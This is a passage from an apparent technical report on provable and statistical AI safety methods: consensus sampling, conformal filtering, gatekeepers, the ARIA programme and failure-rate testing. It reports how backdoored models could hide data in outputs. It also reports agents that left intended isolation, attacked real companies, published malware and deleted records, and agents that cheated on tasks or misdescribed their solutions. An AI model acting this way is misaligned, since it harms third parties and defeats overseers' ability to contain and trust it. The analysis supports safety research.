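Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis. Suppose that under three hypotheses a person would choose action A with a probability of 90%, 80% and 70%, and one of two other actions the rest of the time. If each of those two has zero probability under at least one hypothesis, the imitator chooses A with a probability of 70% and defers to a person in the other 30% of cases. As long as one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the trusted person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would.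 Any KL limit relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the person.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes abstains and asks for help. An earlier theorem shows that the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, so requests eventually become rare. This may happen slowly, since the theorem allows a rate of nearly 1% after a million steps. Keeping the agent close to human behaviour also limits how far it can surpass people. Nobody knows how to compute even a good approximation of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

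### Consensus sampling

A developer with several models may trust most of them without knowing which ones. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a method for k models of which at least s are safe:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would give y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
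4. Otherwise start again, and abstain after R failed rounds.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models would give an answer with probabilities of 2%, 3% and 90%, the method accepts it only 8% of the time, because an answer that one model favours so strongly is suspicious. If the probabilities are 2%, 2% and 3%, the method accepts the answer 86% of the time.

The theorem states that, for every set U of unsafe answers,

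Pr[the answer is in U] ≤ R × (the average risk of the s safest models)

For the proof, let f(y) be the average probability of y over all k models, and g(y) the average of the s smallest of these probabilities. One round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). By definition, g(y) is at most the average probability of y over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over U shows that one round's risk is at most the average risk of the s safest models, so the risk over R rounds is at most R times that average. R therefore has the same role as 1/q in the quantilizer, and neither method requires anyone to define what is unsafe.

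This matters for harms that nobody can see in the output. A malicious model can undetectably hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture, but the picture is still far more probable under that model than under the others. The theorem also implies that a hidden message can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer. At R = 4 that is 2.3 bits, so leaking a 20-digit number (67 bits) would take at least 29 answers. The protection doesn't prevent a leak that builds up over many requests.

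### When consensus sampling abstains

The method is useful only if the safe models often give the same answers. Kalai and colleagues measure this by their overlap, which takes the smallest probability that any safe model gives to each answer and adds up these minimums. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer. When most of the models are safe, the probability of abstention is at most

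(1 − overlap/s)ᴿ

With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. This limit falls to 35% after ten rounds and 1% after 44, but 44 rounds also raise the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can abstain less without a weaker worst-case guarantee.

Long texts are the main difficulty. If two models overlap by 99% on each word, they may overlap by as little as 0.7% on a 500-word answer. Reducing the abstention rate below 10% could then take about 700 rounds. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and cite earlier experiments that found this in models trained by the same method. They suggest keeping answers short, or having large models give hints to a small trusted model that writes the final text.

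Their own test avoided the difficulty by using one image model as both safe models and a version that hid card numbers as the third. Over 30 prompts, picking a model at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With two identical safe models, the theory predicts abstention rates of about 50% and 6%, and the results are consistent with this given the small sample. The test confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but it did not include models from different developers, which are the most likely to fail independently.

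The safe models also have to be safe on the given prompt. An attacker who uses a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, would have to plant it in several models. But some jailbreaks work on many models, and if they work on the supposedly safe ones, the guarantee allows a high risk. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by recording the acceptance probability after failed rounds. It also identifies and excludes models that are unsafe for a particular task.

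### Deleting uncertain claims

A conformal method uses a set of labelled examples to choose how cautious a system should be. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this to whole answers from GPT-4, then a leading model. Their system splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for example by counting how often the claim reappears when the model answers again. It then deletes every claim scoring below a threshold and joins the rest.

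To set the threshold, people first label the claims in the answers to n calibration questions as true or false. For each question, the system finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. It sorts these n thresholds from smallest to largest and, for an allowed error rate α, uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 50 questions and an allowed error rate of 20%, that is the 41st.

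The proof assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, which means that all 51 are equally likely to have come in any order. The new question's threshold is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It is among the lowest 41 with probability 41/51, just over 80%, and in that case the filter removes every false claim. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model works or how good the scores are, but with poor scores the filter has to remove many true claims along with the false ones.

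Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers from each of three collections. An answer counts as correct only if all its remaining claims are true. The figures are approximate.

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| Google searches | 78% | 93% | 25% |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | 10% |

In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for instance, the filter removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. The result still serves a reader who wants a reliable outline, but not one who wants the date of birth. Deleting a step from a mathematical argument can make the rest useless even if every remaining line is true, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) also requires the remaining claims to be coherent.

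At higher targets, the system often deletes its entire answer. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual measure counts an empty answer as correct, so a system can meet its target while telling users nothing. They propose reporting the share of answers that aren't empty and the share that still contain enough information to answer the question.

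They also tried giving the language models reference texts, an empirical method with no guarantee. This improved the answers at every model size they tested, and with a good reference a small model wrote about obscure people roughly as well as much larger ones. Unlike a filter, which can only remove claims, references can add correct information. A developer who mainly wants better answers should therefore improve the references first.

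### When new questions differ from the calibration set

The 80% is an average over all questions. If half the questions are about famous people and 95% of those answers are correct, the rate for the other half can be as low as 65%. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) therefore adjusts the filter to the topic. It also trains the scoring so that the filter deletes fewer true claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives a separate guarantee for each group of questions. Small groups have few calibration examples, so they get stricter thresholds and lose more claims.

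The guarantee can fail if the system changes after calibration. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then used it on answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of correct answers fell below the target, especially for mathematics and at high targets. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the target rate, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

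Even a routine technical change can have this effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. The researchers kept the questions the same but changed the temperature, which controls how random the output is, or stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. These changes altered the scores enough that tests under the original settings substantially overstated reliability. A company that compresses its model to cut costs would have to recalibrate it.

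The guarantee also covers only what the labels measure. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a claim counts as true if a checking function, which may be a language model, finds enough support for it in a reference answer. An answer can pass this test and still mislead by leaving something out. Honesty would be harder to specify than support from a reference.

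### What each method gives up and has to trust

| Method | What it gives up | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Rare, brilliant actions, and most of the gain from long plans | The base distribution and its rate of disaster |
| Pessimistic imitator | Actions on which plausible hypotheses disagree, and the time of the people it asks | That one of the hypotheses is true |
| Consensus sampling | Answers that only one model would give, and most long answers if overlap is low | That at least s models are safe on the prompt |
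| Conformal filtering | Detail, and often the whole answer at high targets | The labels, and that questions and settings stay the same |

Quantilizers and consensus sampling limit risk to a multiple of a baseline risk, so developers can't calculate the limit without knowing the baseline. If the base distribution's rate of disaster could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand, a factor of 100 gives a limit between one in 10,000 and one in ten. Developers would have to estimate that rate by testing, which is a poor way to measure rare disasters.

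Conformal filtering measures the error rate itself, but it needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled examples to guarantee an error rate of at most α without always returning empty answers. A 10% error rate requires nine examples, and a rate of one in a million requires 999,999. The method therefore suits frequent, tolerable errors, such as wrong dates in biographies, as long as the system doesn't change after calibration.

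Consensus sampling looks most practical for short decisions, such as whether to approve a payment. Independent models can overlap substantially on a yes-or-no answer, and when their answers differ, a person can decide.

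## Guaranteed safe AI: the proposal, its critics and a British research programme

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove that an AI system's actions will keep the outside world within stated bounds. This would limit the harm itself, rather than limiting it to a multiple of some baseline risk. They call a system with such a proof guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple launched a £59 million British government programme based on the idea. Two of his co-authors, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, go further and argue that nothing else will keep very powerful AI under control.

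### How the proposal works

The proposal adds three components to an AI system. The world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, usually by limiting the probability of bad ones. The verifier proves that an output meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least proves a limit on the probability of failure.

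Suppose an AI schedules power stations, and the specification limits the chance of a blackout in the next hour to one in a million. The AI proposes a schedule with a proof that it meets this limit. A small, trusted program called a gatekeeper checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the schedule takes effect. Otherwise, an older, simpler scheduler takes over. Nobody has to understand how the AI found the schedule, because the proof concerns only the schedule itself.

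Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Low | Intermediate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world |
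| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | 7: everything people might want in any situation |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 8: automated search with a known limit on what it has not yet covered | 10: a proved limit on the failure rate, with a proof short enough for people to check |

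They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Automated attack programs, which developers already use to test their models, are at level 4 or 5. For the world model, ordinary software proofs reach level 5. A proof that a program never misuses its memory holds wherever the program runs correctly, so unlike a proof that a car won't hit anybody, it needs no description of traffic or weather.

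Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can list everything a pedestrian might do instead of predicting what she will do. The verifier then has to show that a self-driving car is safe in every case. One system can also combine models of different strictness, with a very strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### Neural networks for avoiding collisions

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test because engineers can write down what they want and the physics is well understood. The ACAS Xu system tells a drone how to turn when another aircraft comes near. It was designed around an advice table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computer. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which take up about three megabytes in total, to imitate the table.

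Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the intruder, its heading relative to the drone, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice: do nothing, or make a weak or strong turn left or right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft come close in height determine which of the 45 networks the drone uses.

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that proves properties of such networks by searching for counterexamples. To prove that a network always advises a strong right turn in some situation, Reluplex looks for any input in that situation for which other advice scores better. If it shows there is none, the property holds.

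The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, the steps that replace negative numbers with zero. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard method called simplex can solve quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Reluplex starts with a trial solution that may break some of the ReLU rules, and repairs the broken ones one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when it repeatedly fails to repair the same ReLU, so it can often rule out a huge number of combinations together.

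Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties, some for a single network and some for most of the 45. They proved that one network always advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Proving that the same network advises no turn when the intruder is far enough away took about two days of computing. Another property was false. If the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should repeat that advice or cancel it, but Reluplex found an input for which it does neither. Reluplex ran out of time checking whether one network ever advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height.

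These networks have about 13,000 parameters each, so VaultGemma is about 75,000 times as large. Later verifiers can check most of the same properties in seconds and can handle much larger networks. However, Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case time almost certainly grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Even faster verifiers will therefore still have a limit on network size.

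Even a proof of all ten properties would not show that the drone avoids collisions. The properties relate one input to one piece of advice, but a collision depends on successive pieces of advice, how quickly the drone turns, and what the intruder does meanwhile. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that, without a world model, a verifier can prove facts about a system's outputs but not about their outcomes.

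### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can avoid verifying the network by adding a simple backup controller and a monitor. The backup might only be able to turn hard right. The engineers prove that this manoeuvre prevents a collision if it begins early enough, and program the monitor to hand over control while there is still time for the manoeuvre to work. Until then, the network can give any advice without compromising safety. Control engineers call this a simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method above).

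The amount of capability lost depends on how cautious the world model is. Suppose a drone and an intruder fly straight towards each other at the same height, each at 100 metres per second. The backup turns the drone by 3 degrees per second, and the aircraft must stay at least 150 metres apart. Geometry gives the distance at which the backup has to take over.

| What the intruder might do | Distance at takeover |
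|---|---|
| Fly straight on | 1.5 km |
| Turn the same way as the drone, half as sharply | 2.1 km |
| Turn the same way, as sharply as the drone | 4.0 km |

In the third case, the drone has to turn away completely, and the backup takes control 20 seconds before the aircraft would meet. The proof is correct in every row, as long as the intruder does nothing worse than the model allows. But a monitor built on the third row's assumptions will interrupt many flights that would have been safe. If it uses the first row's assumptions instead, it can fail when the intruder's pilot makes an unlucky turn.

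A shield applies the same idea to an agent that learns by trial and error. It blocks any action that could later make a violation unavoidable. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several simulated tasks. In one, an agent controlled the valve of a 100-litre tank and had to keep the tank from filling up or running dry. The tank could gain up to 2 litres a second with the valve open and lose up to 1 litre a second with it closed. The valve had to stay in each position for at least three seconds.

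The agent's reward depended on energy use, but the shield could be built from the rules and the possible flows alone. Opening the valve can add 6 litres before the agent is allowed to close it again, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. It also blocks closing it below 4 litres. The agent is free to choose over about nine tenths of the tank. The shielded agents never broke the rules, and they learnt faster than the unshielded ones because they spent no time on disastrous actions. The safe fallback therefore hardly reduced the reward in this task. The loss would be larger where the best rewards lie close to danger, as they do for a drone that saves fuel by flying straight through busy airspace.

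### The claim that only proof is enough

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable general AI. They expect a very capable AI to find and exploit every weakness in the systems around it, so testing for known weaknesses will fail. But even the most intelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible. They also think AI will make proof practical, since an untrusted AI can search for a proof and a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

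Dalrymple and colleagues extend their plan down to the hardware. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof based on physics, and engineers would combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs rest on those of the parts. Simple specifications would be enough for some applications, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a chip that works only in certain places or for a limited time, and a device that erases its secret keys if anybody tampers with it.

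Tegmark and Omohundro are right that tests can't rule out attacks nobody has thought of, but calling provably safe systems the "only" path to controllable AGI is too strong. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Civil engineers achieved this with theory, tests and large safety margins, not machine-checked proofs about each bridge. The comparison doesn't settle the matter for AI, because a bridge doesn't look for its own weak points, as an AI might. It does show that there are many levels of rigour between improvised testing and formal proof.

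### Whether the physical world can be modelled

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, thinks the physical world is the main obstacle. Formal proofs need precise rules, and he argues that chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set. Predictions also need accurate starting data, and nobody can measure a human body or a city in enough detail. Even after a proof about a design succeeds, somebody has to check that the machine in the laboratory still matches the design. That inspection takes access, labour and trust, whereas a mathematician can check the proof on her own computer.

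Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the proposal moves the safety problem without solving it, because its supporters still have to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they asked directly what could go wrong and why.

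Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, who now runs the British programme, replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if it can't predict the exact temperature. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. She adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, but that in this one they are at least written down where others can check them.

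Ammann's reply answers the demand for complete knowledge. In the drone example, nobody needs to predict the intruder's path if the proof covers every turn it could make. But the less people know, the more they must restrict the AI to get a guarantee. Engineers know how sharply an aircraft can turn, so they can choose a safe takeover distance that still leaves the drone useful. Nobody knows similar limits on how a conversation might change a person's mind, and under a model that allowed for every reaction, the AI couldn't say anything.

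### The example of DNA synthesis

The two sides have argued most concretely about machines that make DNA to order, which a terrorist or an AI could use to build a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds took this to require proof that a sequence is safe for humans, and said such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that predicting how harmful a virus is would require simulating a whole body at the molecular level.

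Ammann suggests a much more limited calculation. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so one could compare each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. She accepts this loss, and says the full plan is too hard for current technology.

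Her answer removes the need to simulate a body, but scientists would still have to predict each of those interactions reliably, and the surface proteins involved vary between people. Ammann's test also covers only one kind of harm. Some bacteria make people ill by releasing toxins without entering their cells, so a machine that passed it could still produce something dangerous.

Omohundro says he proposed that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences, not that a machine judge which sequences are safe. The machine would come with a proof that it makes only the sequences on the list. This is possible in software, since checking a list is a simple task with an exact specification, but the physical machine would still need protection against tampering. The main drawback is that a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for the board to approve it.

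Hatfield-Dodds is still right that the problem has moved, in this case to the board's biologists, who now have to decide what is dangerous without a proof. But moving it was useful, because the board can take weeks over a decision and consult whomever it likes, and an attacker who controls the laboratory's computer can no longer order a sequence that the board hasn't seen.

### Designing systems to be provable

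Hatfield-Dodds also objects that nobody can usefully verify even a language model with only a few billion parameters. Verifiers often treat the numbers in a network as exact, although computers round them, and he says this makes the verifiers' conclusions irrelevant. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding is a real problem when they used rounding errors to fool image classifiers on pictures for which a verifier had certified them as robust.

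Omohundro agrees that verifying such large networks directly is unlikely to be practical. He would put no limits on what the network computes, but would require it to supply a proof with each solution and have a gatekeeper check the proof. This fully answers the objection about parameters when the solution has an exact specification, as a program can. Claude and other models produced the software proofs of 2026 this way, and those proofs are valid even though nobody has verified the models.

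He gives a similar answer to people who point out that no method can decide every question about every program. Engineers can design programs that are easy to prove things about, and reject the rest, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. seL4's programmers avoided function pointers for this reason. The drawback is that the gatekeeper also rejects safe solutions for which the AI can't find a proof.

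Good design helps less when a system affects things its designers don't control. A programmer would need an exact description of somebody else's server, including its unknown bugs, to prove that her program's messages will never trigger one of them. A gatekeeper for an agent on the open internet would face this problem with every message it let through.

A dishonest AI might also hide a message in a solution that meets the specification. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it could communicate at most one bit. But few practical tasks have a single correct answer. If 1,000 delivery schedules are acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry about 10 bits, so seven schedules would be enough to leak a credit card number. Where a unique solution is impossible, Ammann would accept a limit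 on the AI's choice, which gives a weaker guarantee.

### Which tasks the guarantee could cover

Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters change their claims to suit the argument. They choose well-understood, closed tasks when discussing whether guarantees are feasible, but talk about the dangers of general AI when discussing why guarantees matter. He also thinks it is inconsistent to plan for monitors to detect unexpected behaviour if one already has a guarantee.

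The point about monitors is the weaker one. Since any guarantee depends on its assumptions, it makes sense to watch whether they still hold and to have a backup ready. The drone's monitor should also take over if an intruder turns more sharply than the model allows, although by then it may be too late.

His main complaint is fair, and Ammann largely concedes it. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe, and she doesn't offer it as a complete solution to AI risk. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems, and hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage. She also expects verified software to protect infrastructure from AI systems that have no guarantee. These are good reasons to fund the research, but they are far from showing that provable safety can control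 general AI.

Competition is a further problem. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit, verified software at the tasks machine learning does best, so somebody will use it. He also argues that restricting AI to answering formal questions won't last, because a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out each answer automatically.

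Omohundro's reply depends on governments. If powerful AI needs enormous data centres, regulators can control it there. He acknowledges that small models may become powerful enough to cause harm, in which case he would rely on making infrastructure too secure to attack. Neither measure stops a company from releasing an agent without a gatekeeper. No proof can prevent this either, because the developer has to choose to use a gatekeeper.

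### ARIA's original plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that might not otherwise happen. Its Safeguarded AI programme has tested the proposal in practice, though not independently, since it was directed first by Dalrymple and then by Ammann. The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027.

According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the original plan was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was also meant to help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

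The plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would develop languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A new non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper to real industries. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams had been funded for the third part.

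One of those teams studied medicine supply chains. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled their work mathematically, identified the most promising uses, and is now developing products with industrial partners. This is sensible preparation, but ARIA doesn't report that any gatekeeper has yet controlled a real supply chain.

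### The cancelled machine-learning phase

ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals for the £18 million, according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. Applications for the single grant were due on 1 October 2025, according to ARIA's call, but ARIA cancelled the competition close to that deadline.

Dalrymple explained the decision to stop in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). For a year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants anyway. When a colleague asked why they didn't stop, he quickly agreed that they should.

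The money went to the tools instead. This fits the original argument quite well, since supporters had always expected AI to take over the work of writing proofs. The AI-written proofs of 2026 suggest Dalrymple judged this correctly.

ARIA then cancelled a planned second call for applications to physical systems, for a reason more damaging to the proposal. ARIA writes that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The gatekeeper was meant to offer a much safer way to use powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. If anybody can use a high-risk model directly, a gatekeeper protects only those who choose it and does not stop a criminal from using the same model without one.

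The revised thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

ARIA's experience supports Hatfield-Dodds's objection about competition more than Dickson's about physics. ARIA changed direction because it no longer looked likely that everyone would use gatekeepers in time, not because it found that a power grid was impossible to model well enough. It left that question mostly untested. Its move to software doesn't answer Dickson, because software is much easier to prove things about. Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

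### The tools and the turn to cybersecurity

The tools are meant to let many AI agents write and check very large proofs at the same time. ARIA wants a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. A specification could, for instance, limit how much an AI's action raises the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

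For neural controllers, the programme relies on certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. Suppose a controller halves any deviation from a grid's correct frequency each second. The square of the deviation can serve as a certificate because it falls by three quarters every second, which proves that the frequency will return to normal without anyone having to trace its path. People can't write down a suitable quantity by hand for a complicated controller, but a neural network may be able to learn one. The verifier then has to show that this quantity falls from every state the model allows.

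The thesis also includes research on tasks that proof checkers can't do for people, such as finding hidden assumptions and deciding together which risks are acceptable. It lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. This matters because people also want AI to help write the specifications, and a proof checker would not detect a misleading specification written by a misaligned AI.

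In May 2026 ARIA invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. In its call for proposals, ARIA argued that defenders have to secure every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses. Proof could change this balance by eliminating whole classes of weakness, as HACMS had already shown on a small scale.

Each building team could receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and a separate team of attackers £2 million to £3 million, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice about the call. The teams work in eight-week cycles so they can raise their ambitions as AI improves, and the attackers test every verified system. Including these tests is much better than relying on the proofs alone, since most bugs in earlier verified systems were in the surrounding code and assumptions.

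ARIA had set aside £20 million for the call, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, and eventually awarded £22 million, more than a third of the programme's budget, to eight projects. The projects range from software for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. At the beginning of December 2026, ARIA's programme page listed no results from them. The containment software is the closest to the original gatekeeper, but it would only restrict what an agent can reach on a computer, without proving that the agent's actions are safe for the outside world.

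## Which alignment properties could be guaranteed

Besides containment, people want an AI system to be honest, stay within its authority and accept shutdown. Three tests help to show which of these alignment properties a proof could cover: whether people can define the property precisely, whether anyone can check it, and whether the guarantee would still hold after changes such as new tools, new users or a clever attacker. These tests are easiest to meet for properties of a system's surroundings and hardest for a model's intentions.

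### Isolation, permissions and off switches

Network isolation is easy to specify. It means that no chain of permitted connections leads from the model's machine to the internet. Engineers can list every machine and every permitted connection, and a program can quickly check the list for such a chain. The proof needs a description of only the network, so it avoids the objection that nobody can model the outside world accurately enough.

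*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to find secret text on a fictional target's computer. Each was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the online library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

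Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A proof of isolation would therefore have prevented them, but only if it covered the network as it actually was. A proof about the intended design would have been correct but wouldn't have helped. The check has to read the settings of the live machines, and engineers have to repeat it whenever those settings change.

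Two other incidents in 2026 show what such a check would miss. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so no proof of isolation could have applied. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Correct network settings don't help if the software that enforces them has a flaw, and ruling out such a flaw takes a proof about the software itself, like the one for seL4.

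Isolating an agent removes little useful capability in a test but a lot in a product, since an agent without internet access can't book a flight. Permissions are less restrictive. seL4's developers proved that programs can't change data without permission, and information-flow rules like CaMeL's apply a similar idea to an agent's emails and files. But somebody has to decide what to permit. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and treated being able to reach it as permission to attack.

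An off switch also has a simple specification, for instance that every process running the model stops within one second of a signal. The guarantee depends on isolation, because a copy of the model could be running somewhere else, and on somebody sending the signal. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found the first three incidents only later, by searching about 141,000 transcripts, so even a perfect off switch would have gone unused. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task, so models may also need a reliable way to stop their own tasks.

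### Failure rates on known inputs

Isolation limits the damage a model can do, but people also want to know how often it misbehaves. If failures are independent and each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. If each trial lasted ten hours, like the shortest of Anthropic's runs, 10,000 agents running continuously would need about four months. A single failure would raise the bound to 4.7/n, so the testers would need 4.7 million trials to reach one in a million.

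The rule applies to networks of any size and doesn't require anyone to understand how they work. But testers have to draw the trials at random from the inputs the model will receive in use and notice every failure.

Published tests are far smaller. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

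Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If a model never cheated in 125 runs of 25 scenarios, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as 2.4%. Repeated runs of one scenario also tend to have the same result. If they always did, the 125 runs would only be as informative as 25, and the true rate could be as high as 11%. Gray Swan designed the scenarios rather than sampling them from real work, so the rates are useful for comparing models but don't bound how often an agent will cheat in a particular company.

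Failures are also hard to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that testers usually rely on people or language models to detect cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others. If a judge detects only 80% of failures, finding none in n trials bounds the true rate at 3.75/n instead of 3/n, and testers can't make that correction unless they know the judge's detection rate.

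In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2. An automatic grader flagged some of the model's solutions as cheating, and peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the descriptions didn't match those in the code.

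### When real use differs from the tests

A bound on the failure rate measured in tests can still hold in a weaker form if real use differs modestly from the tests. If no input is more than 100 times as likely in real use as in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most 100-fold, by the same arithmetic as for a quantilizer. But if real use includes a kind of input that the tests left out, no such multiple exists, and the test results no longer limit the failure rate.

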